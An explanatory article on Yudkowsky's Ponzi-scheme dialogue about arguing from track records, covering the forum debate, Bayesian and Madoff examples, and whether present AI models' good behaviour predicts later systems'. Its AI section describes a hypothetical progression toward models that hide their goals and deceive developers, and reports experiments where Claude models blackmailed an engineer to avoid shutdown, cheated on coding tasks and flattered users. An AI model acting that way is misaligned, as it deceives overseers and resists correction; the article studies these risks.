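# "Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology: Yudkowsky's Ponzi-scheme dialogue on predicting from a track record

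## What the dialogue says and whom it answers

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) is a philosophical dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. It is about the track-record argument, the argument that something will keep happening because it has happened every time so far. In the dialogue, a salesman uses this argument to sell a fraudulent investment. He says that every past investor who asked for their money back received it with a large profit, so the next investors will profit too, and that anyone who predicts otherwise has abandoned evidence for speculation. Yudkowsky then discusses the claim that much more capable AI models will behave well toward people because present models do, which he thinks has the same form. Few of the readers who answered him defended the salesman. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone in the real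 debate over AI reasons that way.

Yudkowsky first published the text as a thread on X. On 14 March 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, copied it to the forum with Yudkowsky's permission and under Yudkowsky's account. According to *Rat Traps*, an Asterisk essay on the blogs of the "rationalist" movement, Yudkowsky was a prominent contributor to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment, and spun LessWrong off from it in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. So Yudkowsky is a party to the dispute that the dialogue takes up in its third part, as his readers in 2024 knew.

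### The scheme, the speakers and the four parts

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. It is named after Charles Ponzi, who promised investors a 50 percent return in 45 days in Boston in 1920. Such a scheme has little or no real business behind it, so it lasts only while new deposits cover the withdrawals. During that time it is hard to tell from a successful fund, because people who withdraw their money do receive it.

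In Yudkowsky's version, Bernie Bankman manages Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, which has returned 144 percent of their stake to investors after two years, or 20 percent a year compounded. Bankman, who never speaks in the dialogue, is evidently named after two financiers, Bernard Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried. Madoff reported steady gains to clients for decades before his fund, the largest known Ponzi scheme, collapsed in December 2008. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud four months before the dialogue appeared.

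Five characters do. The Spokesperson sells the investment. The Epistemologist (epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies a belief) argues against the sales pitch and largely speaks for Yudkowsky. The Scientist accepts the Epistemologist's logic but keeps feeling that the Spokesperson has a point. The Listener asks for an easier example, and the Heckler shouts a single question near the end. The text has four parts:

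1. The Spokesperson and the Epistemologist argue over whether past payments show that the next investors will profit. The Epistemologist's main reply concerns the bridging premise, the unobserved "if X, then Y" that connects a past observation X to a prediction Y.
2. The Scientist asks whether the Spokesperson's forecast is at least *more* empirical than its rival, and the Epistemologist tries to say what virtue it does have.
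3. The Listener asks for a simpler case. The Epistemologist offers the future of AI, and the two apply the same reasoning to it.
4. The Scientist asks when a short argument deserves more trust than a long one. The Heckler brings up the "outside view", a forecast made from how similar past cases turned out, and the Epistemologist gives conditions for using it.

The third part depends on a joke that a newcomer could miss, which is that the characters' world reverses the real one. They find Bankman's business strange and unfamiliar, but everyone in their world agrees about AI, and a worldwide ban on overly advanced models is in force. The Epistemologist can therefore use AI as the uncontroversial example, and the Scientist can interrupt to say that "nobody could possibly be foolish enough" to infer the safety of very capable models from the good behaviour of weak ones. Yudkowsky wrote the line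 for readers who believe that some people do exactly that, and it caused as much offence as anything in the text.

### Anti-epistemology

The term "anti-epistemology" predates the dialogue. Yudkowsky uses it for false rules of reasoning that protect a claim from examination. His 2008 essay "Dark Side Epistemology" described how someone who defends one false belief can end up defending such rules as well. In his example, a person believes there is a dragon in the garage. When a friend asks for evidence, the believer has none and replies that beliefs about dragons don't require any. This reply adds a mistake about how to think to the original mistake about the garage, and other people may pick up the false rule and apply it to other subjects. Another of his examples is the saying that everyone has a right to their own opinion, when the speaker uses it to avoid giving reasons.

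The Spokesperson in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that extending a series of past payments counts as observation, while every other forecast counts as theory. The Spokesperson also argues that a critic who cannot say when the company will fail holds an unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific view. When the Epistemologist concedes that the optimistic forecast has one merit, that it takes very little thought, the Spokesperson replies that false ideas never have any merit, so admitting one proves the idea true. Later, in the discussion of AI, the Spokesperson rejects any comparison with Bankman because he is made of carbon and the models are made of silicon. By that rule, a single difference between two cases would invalidate every analogy between them.

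Empiricism is an odd candidate for this list because, as the Epistemologist says, it is a real virtue. It means trying to explain what one has observed, gathering more data and testing further predictions. The Spokesperson uses the word to tell people to look at less of the world and then stop thinking. The Epistemologist thinks the particular slogan hardly matters, and that the Spokesperson would have shouted "Robust!" if colleges had taught students to admire that word. It matters more that the person who recommends ignoring everything outside a narrow set of observations also chose the set. In Bankman's case, the company also arranged for the observations to look as they do.

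### The thesis

Yudkowsky's conclusion, stated in the fourth part, is narrower than the tone of the piece suggests. The Epistemologist agrees that there is an art of knowing when to rely on a short argument from closely related data and when to bring in longer reasoning from wider experience. The dialogue does not teach that art. The Epistemologist rejects only the idea that whoever has the shallowest reasoning on the narrowest data should be able to "cry 'Empiricism!' and 'Distrust complications!' and then automatically win". The Scientist points out that the most complicated argument does not automatically win either.

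Asked what people should do instead, the Epistemologist answers, "You talk it out on the object level." That means discussing the matter in dispute, here how funds earn money and what sort of person runs one that never has a bad year, rather than arguing about whose method is more scientific. The Scientist wonders whether the whole lesson is to shut up about epistemology. The Epistemologist partly agrees, but says two careful people may usefully debate whether a particular step in an argument is allowed. The Epistemologist adds that rules of reasoning rarely forbid any further thought.

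This thesis does not imply that a given fund is a fraud or that advanced AI is dangerous. A reader could accept all of it and still think, based on the evidence, that future systems will be safe. Several critics complained that Yudkowsky had made this point far too easy to miss.

### The charge of attacking straw men

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post wrote that the text worked less as a parable about clear thinking than as a way of telling readers to sneer at people who are optimistic about AI. The commenter sorted passages from the third part into straw men (weak positions attributed to opponents who do not hold them), thinly veiled insults and insinuations of bad faith. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had made time to write all this but not to read the detailed critiques by Quintin Pope. In 2023 Pope, a researcher, had published a long set of objections to an interview in which Yudkowsky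 predicted catastrophe.

Two replies denied that Pope was the target. The first said that the dialogue addressed some specific arguments then in circulation and had no evident connection with the recent work of Pope and his allies. The second said that if Pope had not yelled "Empiricism!", the dialogue was not about him, and that it was more about "(some) e/accs". These are effective accelerationists, members of a loose movement that formed on Twitter around 2022. They want technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible, and they see attempts to slow it down as the greater danger.

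The replies are right about Pope. His objections, as other people in the thread summarised them, are largely about mechanism. Yudkowsky often cites human evolution as a warning about AI training, and Pope answers that the two processes differ too much in structure for the warning to apply. Whether or not it is correct, this is an object-level argument, and the Spokesperson never offers one. Pope also joined the thread to say that he stood by nearly everything he had written and that Yudkowsky had ignored a post of his on one item from an earlier essay. Yudkowsky replied that he had answered what Pope called his strongest point, then corrected himself about which of his own works that point concerned.

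The replies did not supply an example of an accelerationist making the argument. The first of the two defenders thought that a few hours' search would turn up reasoning very close to the Spokesperson's, but declined to spend the hours. Another reader did look, and reported the results:

- A search for "AI risk empiricism" led to two essays in defence of empiricism, one of which linked to a statement of the AI company Anthropic's views on safety. The reader found nothing in them like the Spokesperson's promise of certain returns.
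- A sample of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletters, which regularly collect the opinions of people who are not worried, yielded the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wanted to see that "the AI baby is dangerous before we strangle it", and an essay by Jacob Buckman titled "I'm Not Worried About An AI Apocalypse". The reader took both to admit the possibility of danger and to favour waiting for evidence of it.
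- The nearest match was "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published by the investor Marc Andreessen in 2023. The reader thought that it implied a simple extrapolation from the fact that technology in general has not destroyed the world so far.

The reader concluded that Yudkowsky was attacking an exaggerated and simplified version of the last of these views, "in other words, a straw man". The search was short and informal, and it would have missed most of what accelerationists say in passing on social media, where the dialogue itself first appeared. Still, it was more than anyone on the other side had produced. The distinction it drew is a real one, too. To ask for evidence of danger before acting is a policy, and a person can favour it without predicting that no danger will come. (It is a poor policy if the first clear evidence arrives too late to act on, but that is a question about AI and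 has to be argued as one.)

A longer comment took a position between the two camps. The commenter thought the first, second and fourth parts very good, because the Spokesperson in them is plainly a caricature who represents no side in a live controversy. The commenter agreed that people do make the bad argument about AI, but objected that the third part tied it to sceptics of AI risk as a whole and never mentioned that more reasonable arguments sound much like it. The result was something of a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author can defend a modest claim when challenged while readers come to believe a sweeping one. A few sentences on which similar arguments the rebuttal does not refute would have fixed this.

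The dialogue's wording supports this complaint. The Epistemologist attributes the crude extrapolation to "the AI-permitting faction" and "the AI-allowers", and no character on that side offers a better argument. Readers who want AI development to continue for other reasons will not find those reasons in the text.

### The LessWrong review

The argument about the target resumed almost two years later. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* explains that the forum's members choose about fifty of the best posts from two years earlier each year, so the choice among the posts of 2024 began at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the organisers extended the discussion period and, in *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, asked particularly for critical reviews. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists 4,826 posts, 671 nominations, 363 voters and 50 winners. Yudkowsky's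 dialogue was one of the winners, which puts it in roughly the top one percent of the year's posts, though the voters belong to a community he founded. LessWrong now displays the dialogue in its "Best of" collection.

One reviewer, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gave it a vote of +4. The reviewer believed that the argument it rebuts had been circulating in public and had since become less common, perhaps partly because of the dialogue. The reviewer allowed that Yudkowsky might have presented a "weak man", a bad argument that some people really make, as though it represented everyone he disagrees with. But the reviewer knew of no better rebuttal, and offered to lower the vote to +1 if somebody linked to one.

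Another reviewer disputed the premise that people make this argument. In 2024 the reviewer could not find anyone who did, and they still knew of nobody. They reasoned that if Bankman corresponds to OpenAI, the Spokesperson should correspond to OpenAI's representatives, who were not telling the public that, because the company had not killed everyone yet, it never would. The reviewer asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, for examples. Its first concrete suggestion was a 2015 remark by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reviewer rejected it because Ng had allowed that such robots might exist one day. The reviewer granted that many people *act* as if there will never be any surprises, but said they do not argue for it, and thought the essayist Nassim Taleb's writing on rare disasters in finance was a better cure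 for that blindness.

The answer to this review is the best defence of the dialogue in the exchange. Its author claimed to see the argument often, and pointed to people who call human extinction by AI a "hypothetical risk" to end a conversation. Every risk is hypothetical until it happens, so the phrase can end the conversation only if listeners already assume that what nobody has yet seen deserves deep suspicion. The Spokesperson is not meant to be realistic. He is a *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that the same style of argument would vindicate a Ponzi scheme and therefore proves too much.

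The dialogue is a reductio, so it doesn't need a realistic speaker, and the complaint that no actual person talks like the Spokesperson fails. But it refutes only people who rely on the same pattern of reasoning. The "hypothetical risk" example partly shows that such people exist. Some who use the phrase rely on the Spokesperson's rule without stating it, which would also explain why searches did not find the full argument in print. Others mean only that the evidence for a danger is still thin, and a listener needs the rest of the conversation to tell which meaning is intended. The defender named just one text as an instance, the November 2025 essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The sceptical reviewer rejected it, arguing that the essay takes theories about AI seriously and tests them against how models behave.

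## The Ponzi scheme: why past payments do not settle the next one

The Spokesperson is right that the investors who asked Bankman for their money got 144 percent of it back (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The Epistemologist accepts this but points out that the record covers only the people who withdrew. Investors who left their money in do not yet know whether it is there.

### The step that nobody has observed

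Yudkowsky has the Epistemologist divide the sales pitch into two propositions. X is that past investors received 144 percent after two years. Y is that the next investors will too. Observation establishes X, but nobody has observed Y, because it has not happened yet. The Spokesperson needs the premise "if X, then Y" to infer Y from X. Nobody has observed that premise or the critic's, "if X, then not Y". The Spokesperson therefore has to argue for his premise, though his argument may be better than the critic's.

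The Spokesperson could reply that the bridging premise has a record of its own, since each paid round so far has led to another. He never says this in the dialogue, though it is better than the replies he makes. David Hume answered it in the eighteenth century. He pointed out that people cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past by citing the past success of that expectation, because this assumes what they set out to prove. But Hume's argument does not help the critic either, because it applies equally to an honest fund, to tomorrow's sunrise and to everything the critic knows about fraud. It shows that the Spokesperson relies on an assumption, as everyone must, but not whether his is a bad one.

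The case against his assumption is that the cause of the payments is hidden. Bankman may be investing wisely and returning the proceeds, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, and neither explanation has been observed more directly than the other. The Spokesperson asks why a greedy man would hand money back. The Epistemologist answers that repaid investors attract new ones, and that Bankman probably also wants to keep his friends and his comfortable place in society, which often motivate people more than money does. We should therefore expect the payments under both explanations, and they are evidence of honesty only to the extent that a schemer would have been less likely to make them.

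### Is the suspicion unfalsifiable?

The Spokesperson calls the critic's view unfalsifiable because the Epistemologist admits to being unable to say that the company will fail within two years. Even a fraudulent company might find enough new investors, or face few enough withdrawals, to last longer. The Spokesperson's own forecast is bold, and the next round could refute it.

The Epistemologist replies that being easy to refute is convenient in a belief but does not make the belief likely. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss has a 50 percent chance of refuting the second person and no chance of refuting the first. Still, nobody should conclude that coins found in the street always land heads. Similarly, a man running blindly toward a cliff may not know whether he will have gone over the edge in five seconds. The theory "I will fly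 and never die" gives a definite answer about those five seconds, but it is still the worse theory.

The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, gives the same result. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of collapse is 50 percent, a forecaster who says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who says 0 percent scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad.

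The Epistemologist could have gone further, because the suspicion can be tested, though not by waiting two years to see whether the cheque arrives. If Bankman is running a Ponzi scheme, the trades that supposedly earned the profits never took place. The people named as being on the other side of those trades would then have no record of them, which someone could check right away.

### Choosing where the pattern stops

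The Scientist sympathizes with the Spokesperson because "the same again" seems to involve less theory than "a sudden collapse". The Epistemologist asks whether the forecast involving the least theory would then be that Bankman will multiply money by 1.2 every year until after the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, because the observations come from the present social and economic context and should not be extended past, say, a nuclear war.

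The Epistemologist can divide the track record into contexts, since frauds often have a phase in which the operator attracts money and a later one in which he takes it. All the observations come from the earlier phase. When the Scientist proposes keeping to "obvious" contexts, the Epistemologist imagines a troublemaker who says that every measurement of the electron's mass was made before 2025, so none of them is evidence about later years. The date is an obvious context, but the Scientist and the Epistemologist would both reject this argument. The Scientist also expects Bankman's returns to stop once protons decay, though nobody has ever seen a proton decay. He accepts that prediction because it follows from equations that fit other observations well, so he can hardly object when the critic uses wider knowledge to predict a break that nobody has seen.

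The troublemaker's trick resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different forecasts about emeralds that people dig up after the date. The observations fit both words equally well, so we can't use them to choose between the two. A critic who predicts that a pattern will break should give a reason. Nothing happens to emeralds on Goodman's date, but a Ponzi scheme contains a mechanism that ends the payments, so "pays until the money runs out" is not just a grue-like description invented to spoil a good record.

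The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, holds that facts about the particular subject justify inductions, and that no universal rule does. His draft chapter *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2025) uses Marie Curie's inference about the crystals of radium chloride as an example. Haüy's principle, roughly that each crystalline substance has its own characteristic form, justified her inference. Without it, the same specimens would have given her much weaker grounds. For Bankman's investors, the corresponding fact would be a source of profit that can be expected to last, and the Spokesperson never names one.

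Norton is himself an empiricist. He thinks that only experience can support claims about how the world happens to be, and that the facts behind an induction are themselves supported by earlier experience. (He also argues, more controversially, that Hume's problem in its standard forms cannot arise on this account.) His view is a useful corrective to the dialogue, which can make "theory" and "observation" sound like rivals. The theory that the critic uses against Bankman comes from many observations of how people behave with other people's money. Norton rejects a more sceptical empiricism, on which experience teaches us nothing beyond its own content. The Spokesperson could not use that view to sell anything, because on that view the past payments show only that Bankman made them.

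The Epistemologist accepts that it is sometimes right to predict that a pattern will simply continue. Physicists have measured the electron's mass at 911 nonillionths of a gram for a century, and the best forecast for next year is the same figure. Electrons have no known parts that might rearrange and change the result, and no other observation or argument seems relevant. If the payments were the only data in the universe, 1.44 would be the right forecast for Bankman too, and it would be silly to predict a 666-fold return. But people know a lot about funds and the men who run them, including that a reliable 20 percent a year is extremely hard to earn.

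### What three payments are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on what one believes about schemes. Suppose that, before seeing any payments, an investor puts the odds at 9 to 1 that a fund making Bankman's promise is a scheme. Suppose also that an honest fund always pays, while a scheme has a 50 percent chance of failing in each two-year round. A scheme then pays for three rounds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and an honest fund does so with probability 1. Under Bayes' rule, the investor multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, so three paid rounds reduce the odds of a scheme to 9 × 1/8 = 1.125 to 1.

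The fund is now 53 percent likely to be a scheme. The chance that it makes the next payment is about 74 percent, which is the 47 percent chance that it is honest plus half of the 53 percent chance that it is a scheme, because a scheme has an even chance of surviving again. The payment record has changed these estimates a lot, and an investor would be wrong to ignore it.

Now suppose a scheme would certainly have survived those three rounds. A schemer is then exactly as likely as an honest manager to make each payment, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many satisfied customers the Spokesperson produces.

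The true failure rate probably lies between these extremes and rises with time, because the deposits Bankman needs are easy to find at first but grow until he cannot find enough. If he earns nothing and pays each group of investors entirely from the next group's deposits, each group must put in 44 percent more than the one before. After ten rounds, or twenty years, a scheme that began with $1 million needs about $38 million from a single group, and after another ten rounds it needs nearly $1.5 billion. Bankman can put off needing this money by persuading investors to leave theirs in, but what he owes them grows at the same rate.

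The table compares the three assumptions. The last column gives the average amount an investor gets back on a $100 stake in the fourth round, if a failure costs the whole stake.

| Chance that a scheme fails | Odds of a scheme after three paid rounds | Chance of the next payment | Average return on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every round | 1.125 to 1 | 74% | $106 |
| None for three rounds, then 50% | 9 to 1 | 55% | $79 |
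| 5%, 10%, 20%, then 40% | 6.2 to 1 | 66% | $94 |

With the same payments and the same initial suspicion, the investment is slightly profitable on average in the first row and loses money on average in the other two. In the last row, where the failure rate rises, each payment lowers the chance of the next one. That chance is 96 percent before the first payment, then 91, 82 and 66 percent after one, two and three payments. Each payment makes honesty a little more likely but also brings a possible collapse closer, and the second effect is larger. The turkey in the dialogue is in the same situation, because the farmer feeds it every day until just before Thanksgiving.

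### Simple rules and what they assume

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post took the lesson to be that there are no easy rules for predicting when a trend will continue, so people have to compare whole models of the world. Another objected that this is like telling someone who wants to understand a pendulum that there is only fundamental physics. Easy rules do exist within limited areas, and the second commenter's main example was Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the chance of another success under this rule is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For three paid rounds out of three, that is 4/5, or 80 percent.

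The rule treats the trials as random draws from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown, with every mix equally likely beforehand, so the order of the draws should make no difference. Order does matter in a Ponzi scheme, because three payments can come before the collapse but not after it. The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If a thousand people have withdrawn their money and each counts as one, as the Spokesperson's repeated point that *every* investor got paid suggests, the rule gives a 99.9 percent chance that the next person will be paid. But all those people depended on the same man and the same bank account, so they are nowhere near a thousand independent draws.

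Another commenter proposed that a trend which has lasted for some time will, on average, last as long again, because without other information we should assume we are in the middle of it. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a well-known version of this reasoning in 1993. It assumes that we are equally likely to observe a trend at any point in its lifetime. The trend then has an even chance of lasting at least as long again, so "as long again" is the median and not the mean, which is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. A fund that has paid for six years would have a 50 percent chance of lasting at least six more, and a 6/(6 + 2) = 75 percent chance of lasting at least two more.

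Replies to the comment questioned Gott's assumption. One pointed out that most people who see a ship during a voyage see it leaving or entering port. Another said that investment schemes grow exponentially, so people are more likely to encounter one near its peak. For example, if a scheme's deposits grow by 44 percent a round and it collapses after taking in its tenth group, the last group contributed 31 percent of all the money deposited, and the last two groups 53 percent. Under Gott's assumption, the last round would account for only a tenth. The commenter agreed that one must correct for this where possible, but kept the rule as a weak starting point that other information easily overrides. That seems right and is close to what the Epistemologist concedes about the electron.

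In a longer comment, one reader continued the dialogue to try to explain what the Scientist's intuition gets right. The Scientist describes his mind as a market in which many small traders bet on what will happen. A very simple trader has made a lot of money betting that Bankman's fund will keep gaining 20 percent, and simple traders also start with more money than complicated ones. So the trader's prediction deserves some credit, even if other traders can outbid it. The Epistemologist answers that somebody has designed the observations to make that trader rich, and that a mind which gives such traders generous funds will go on being exploited. The Scientist replies that shrewder traders will take the money back as soon as the simple one bets on, say, the Spokesperson's previous company, and may even prompt him to look up how that company did.

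The Scientist finally proposes giving a forecast more credit if a clever arguer could not have made it up afterwards to fit the data. By this rule the Spokesperson deserves some credit, because he was probably promising 20 percent five years ago. The rule works well when the forecaster has no influence on the result, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. But Bankman's company decides whether to send the cheques. Its correct predictions show that it has been able and willing to pay, as a Ponzi schemer with new deposits would also be.

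### Madoff, and the evidence outside the record

One commenter objected that a real empiricist would not look only at the payments, but would also examine the usual return on investments, how the economy might produce a higher one, and the history of Ponzi schemes (though people can dispute which past cases to group Bankman with). In this commenter's view, the dialogue's "scientist" and "empiricist" are "blathering morons", and Yudkowsky has smeared scientists. Another reader answered that the names are only shorthand for three types of people. The objection is fair as a complaint about labels, but the method the commenter recommends is the same as the Epistemologist's. The Madoff case suggests that some real investors do need to be reminded to look beyond past payments.

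In late 1999 the investment firm Rampart asked Harry Markopolos, who worked there, to find out how Bernard Madoff earned his returns so that it could copy them. Markopolos writes in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research in February 2000 proved the fraud mathematically. He first wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that May. He is more cautious in his notes for a further submission, which are among the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) and show how he reasoned.

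Madoff said that he bought 30 to 35 large stocks that tracked the S&P 100 index, sold call options on the index, which gives up some of the gains, and bought put options, which limits the losses. Markopolos compared this story with several things outside Madoff's record:

- Someone who owns stocks should lose money when the market falls, even with some protection. Madoff reported 3 losing months out of 87, when the market had 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 fell 14.58 percent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent.
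- The strategy needed options worth as much as the stocks. Markopolos believed that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion or more, while all the index's outstanding call options on one day in May 2000 covered $7.9 billion. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have held about a third of the market, and Markopolos knew that he did not.
- A publicly traded fund with a similar strategy earned 10.27 percent a year from 1993 to 1999. Madoff reported 15.62 percent.

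Markopolos could make this case without judging Madoff's character. The evidence did not single out a Ponzi scheme, and he listed three possibilities: that Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, that the returns were real but came from something other than the advertised strategy, or that the whole fund was a fraud. He took seriously the idea that Madoff was profiting at the expense of his brokerage customers. He wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud" and asked for an inspection. In the dialogue's terms, the wider data had made one possible hidden cause, an honest fund run as advertised, very hard to believe, but the SEC still had to distinguish among others.

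The same notes describe an investor who reasoned much as the Spokesperson recommends. A London firm that was considering Madoff asked to send in accountants. Madoff refused and said that only his brother could audit the results. The firm invested more than $200 million anyway because the steady returns were so attractive. Laplace's rule, applied to 84 months without a loss out of 87, would have given a 96 percent chance of another such month. That would have been a good forecast of what Madoff's next statement would show, but it had no bearing on whether the money existed.

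The SEC did no better. It received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008, and none led to a competent investigation, according to its Inspector General's report, quoted in beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Testimony published by Courthouse News describes how examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for independent data on Madoff's trades. They never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. The Inspector General's expert thought the reply would have contained enough information to expose the scheme.

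Markopolos could not have said when the fund would fail. He dates the first sign that it was short of money to June 2005, five years after he first wrote to the SEC, and the fund lasted more than three years after that. Throughout that time, the Spokesperson could have pointed to each new payment and asked why the predicted failure had not happened.

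## AI models: what good behaviour so far shows about later systems

In the third part of the dialogue, Yudkowsky replaces Bankman's payments with a series of answers to the question "Has a superintelligence tried to destroy us yet?", which so far are "NO, NO, NO". The faction that wants to lift the worldwide ban on advanced AI tells everyone to expect the series to continue and to distrust any argument longer than that. The Listener replies that an AI model is not a series of electron masses, so people have to think about what may be happening that they can't see.

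This series is even weaker evidence than Bankman's. Nobody had built a superintelligence in any of the years it covers, so it would look the same whether superintelligences are friendly or murderous, whereas Bankman could have failed to pay. A better version of the argument starts from existing models. Most of them are pleasant to users and do roughly what their developers want, so perhaps later ones will behave the same way. The Epistemologist also mentions this version, and the Listener answers it with a story in five stages.

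### The Listener's five stages

1. Models comply, and they are too simple to consider harming humanity. Nobody knows what underlies their behaviour, but there is probably little there to contradict it.
2. Models are "still wild and loose and dumb" but can talk about wiping out humanity, without any deep drive to do so. The Listener's example is "Sydney", the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which threatened some users. The companies then train their models not to talk that way.
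3. Models have more coherent goals. Training can still stop them from announcing that they want to take over the world, much as a parent can beat a seven-year-old into keeping quiet about a wish.
4. Models know what their developers want to see and show it to them. Training can't remove a goal that never affects what a model says or does under observation.
5. Models calculate that they would win a conflict with humanity, and they kill everyone.

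This training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like those they rated highly. If a model stops making threats after RLHF, the developers may have removed whatever caused the threats, or only the threats themselves. Users see the same polite model in both cases. The Listener concludes that from the second stage on, the companies' own training makes the evidence unreliable, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

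Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety when a dangerous system would behave the same way. How weak it is depends on the model's stage. A stage-four model would pass every conversational test that a trustworthy model passes. A stage-three model with bad goals would sometimes reveal them before developers trained it not to, so developers who watch their models during training, and publish what they see, can learn things that users of the finished product can't.

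That doesn't mean later systems will be dangerous. If a schemer and an honest model would behave identically, good behaviour isn't evidence of scheming either, and anyone who treats it as such makes the Spokesperson's mistake in reverse. The last two stages need a separate argument that more capable models will acquire lasting goals that conflict with ours, that they will hide those goals, and that they could win. The Listener presents the stages as a deliberate oversimplification and doesn't argue for these claims. The dialogue's better critics think that what we know about present models counts against them.

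### If today's models are easy to steer

The commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post who liked the other three parts but faulted this one also listed some reasonable arguments that resemble the bad argument, without necessarily endorsing them. One is about how easily developers can steer a model to behave as they intend. If present models are easy to steer, and the steering carries over to new situations, later models will probably be somewhat easier to steer. Developers might then prevent scheming from arising at all.

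This argument works to some extent even if today's models are too simple to scheme. The commenter imagines a world where RLHF is finicky and needs huge amounts of data, and models learn how to accomplish tasks much faster than they learn what people forbid. We would rightly worry more about future systems in that world, so we should worry a little less if training goes well.

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to steer. Suppose also that present models had a 90 percent chance of being easy to steer if advanced ones will be, and a 60 percent chance if advanced ones will not. Finding that present models are easy to steer raises the probability that advanced AI will be too from 50 percent to 60. Finding that they were hard to steer would have lowered it to 20. The good result changes the estimate less than the bad one would have, because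 present models were fairly likely to be easy to steer either way.

Another reader agreed with the commenter and added that human values are less complicated than people expected, since the language model GPT-4 answers many moral questions correctly. This is weaker support, because GPT-4's answers show that a model can predict what people approve of, and a stage-four model would need to do the same in order to deceive them.

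Experiments can test whether steering carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments at the AI company Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model resists similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1 percent.

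The researchers then matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act). The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

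These results are moderately good evidence for the steering argument, because the training differed a lot from the test. The same work also shows that a good test score can be misleading. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations very different from those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

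Two other Anthropic reports give mixed evidence. For *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), researchers had Claude look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. That is encouraging, though the near-copies also improved scores on the target test. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions, often generalises poorly. He adds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail experiments. Only some training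 carries over, and developers have to find out which by trying it.

All of these findings concern models that companies build by present methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2023 in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He thought that nearly the whole case for easy control would no longer hold if developers trained future AI in a substantially different way. A commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue gave a reason to expect such a change. The commenter argued that present models get much of their ability and decency by imitating human text, but will need some training that does not rely on imitation to go far beyond human ability. The commenter expected models to become less safe as they relied less on imitation.

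Kutasov and colleagues have a partial answer. The benefits of their documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than examples. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Human drives or alien ones

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, attack the theory behind the later stages. They are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI models "alien drives", preferences that only partly coincide with being helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares think several kinds of misbehaviour fit this theory: models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and encouraged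 their delusions, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that alien drives should produce alien misbehaviour, but these are all human vices, so they are better evidence for human drives.

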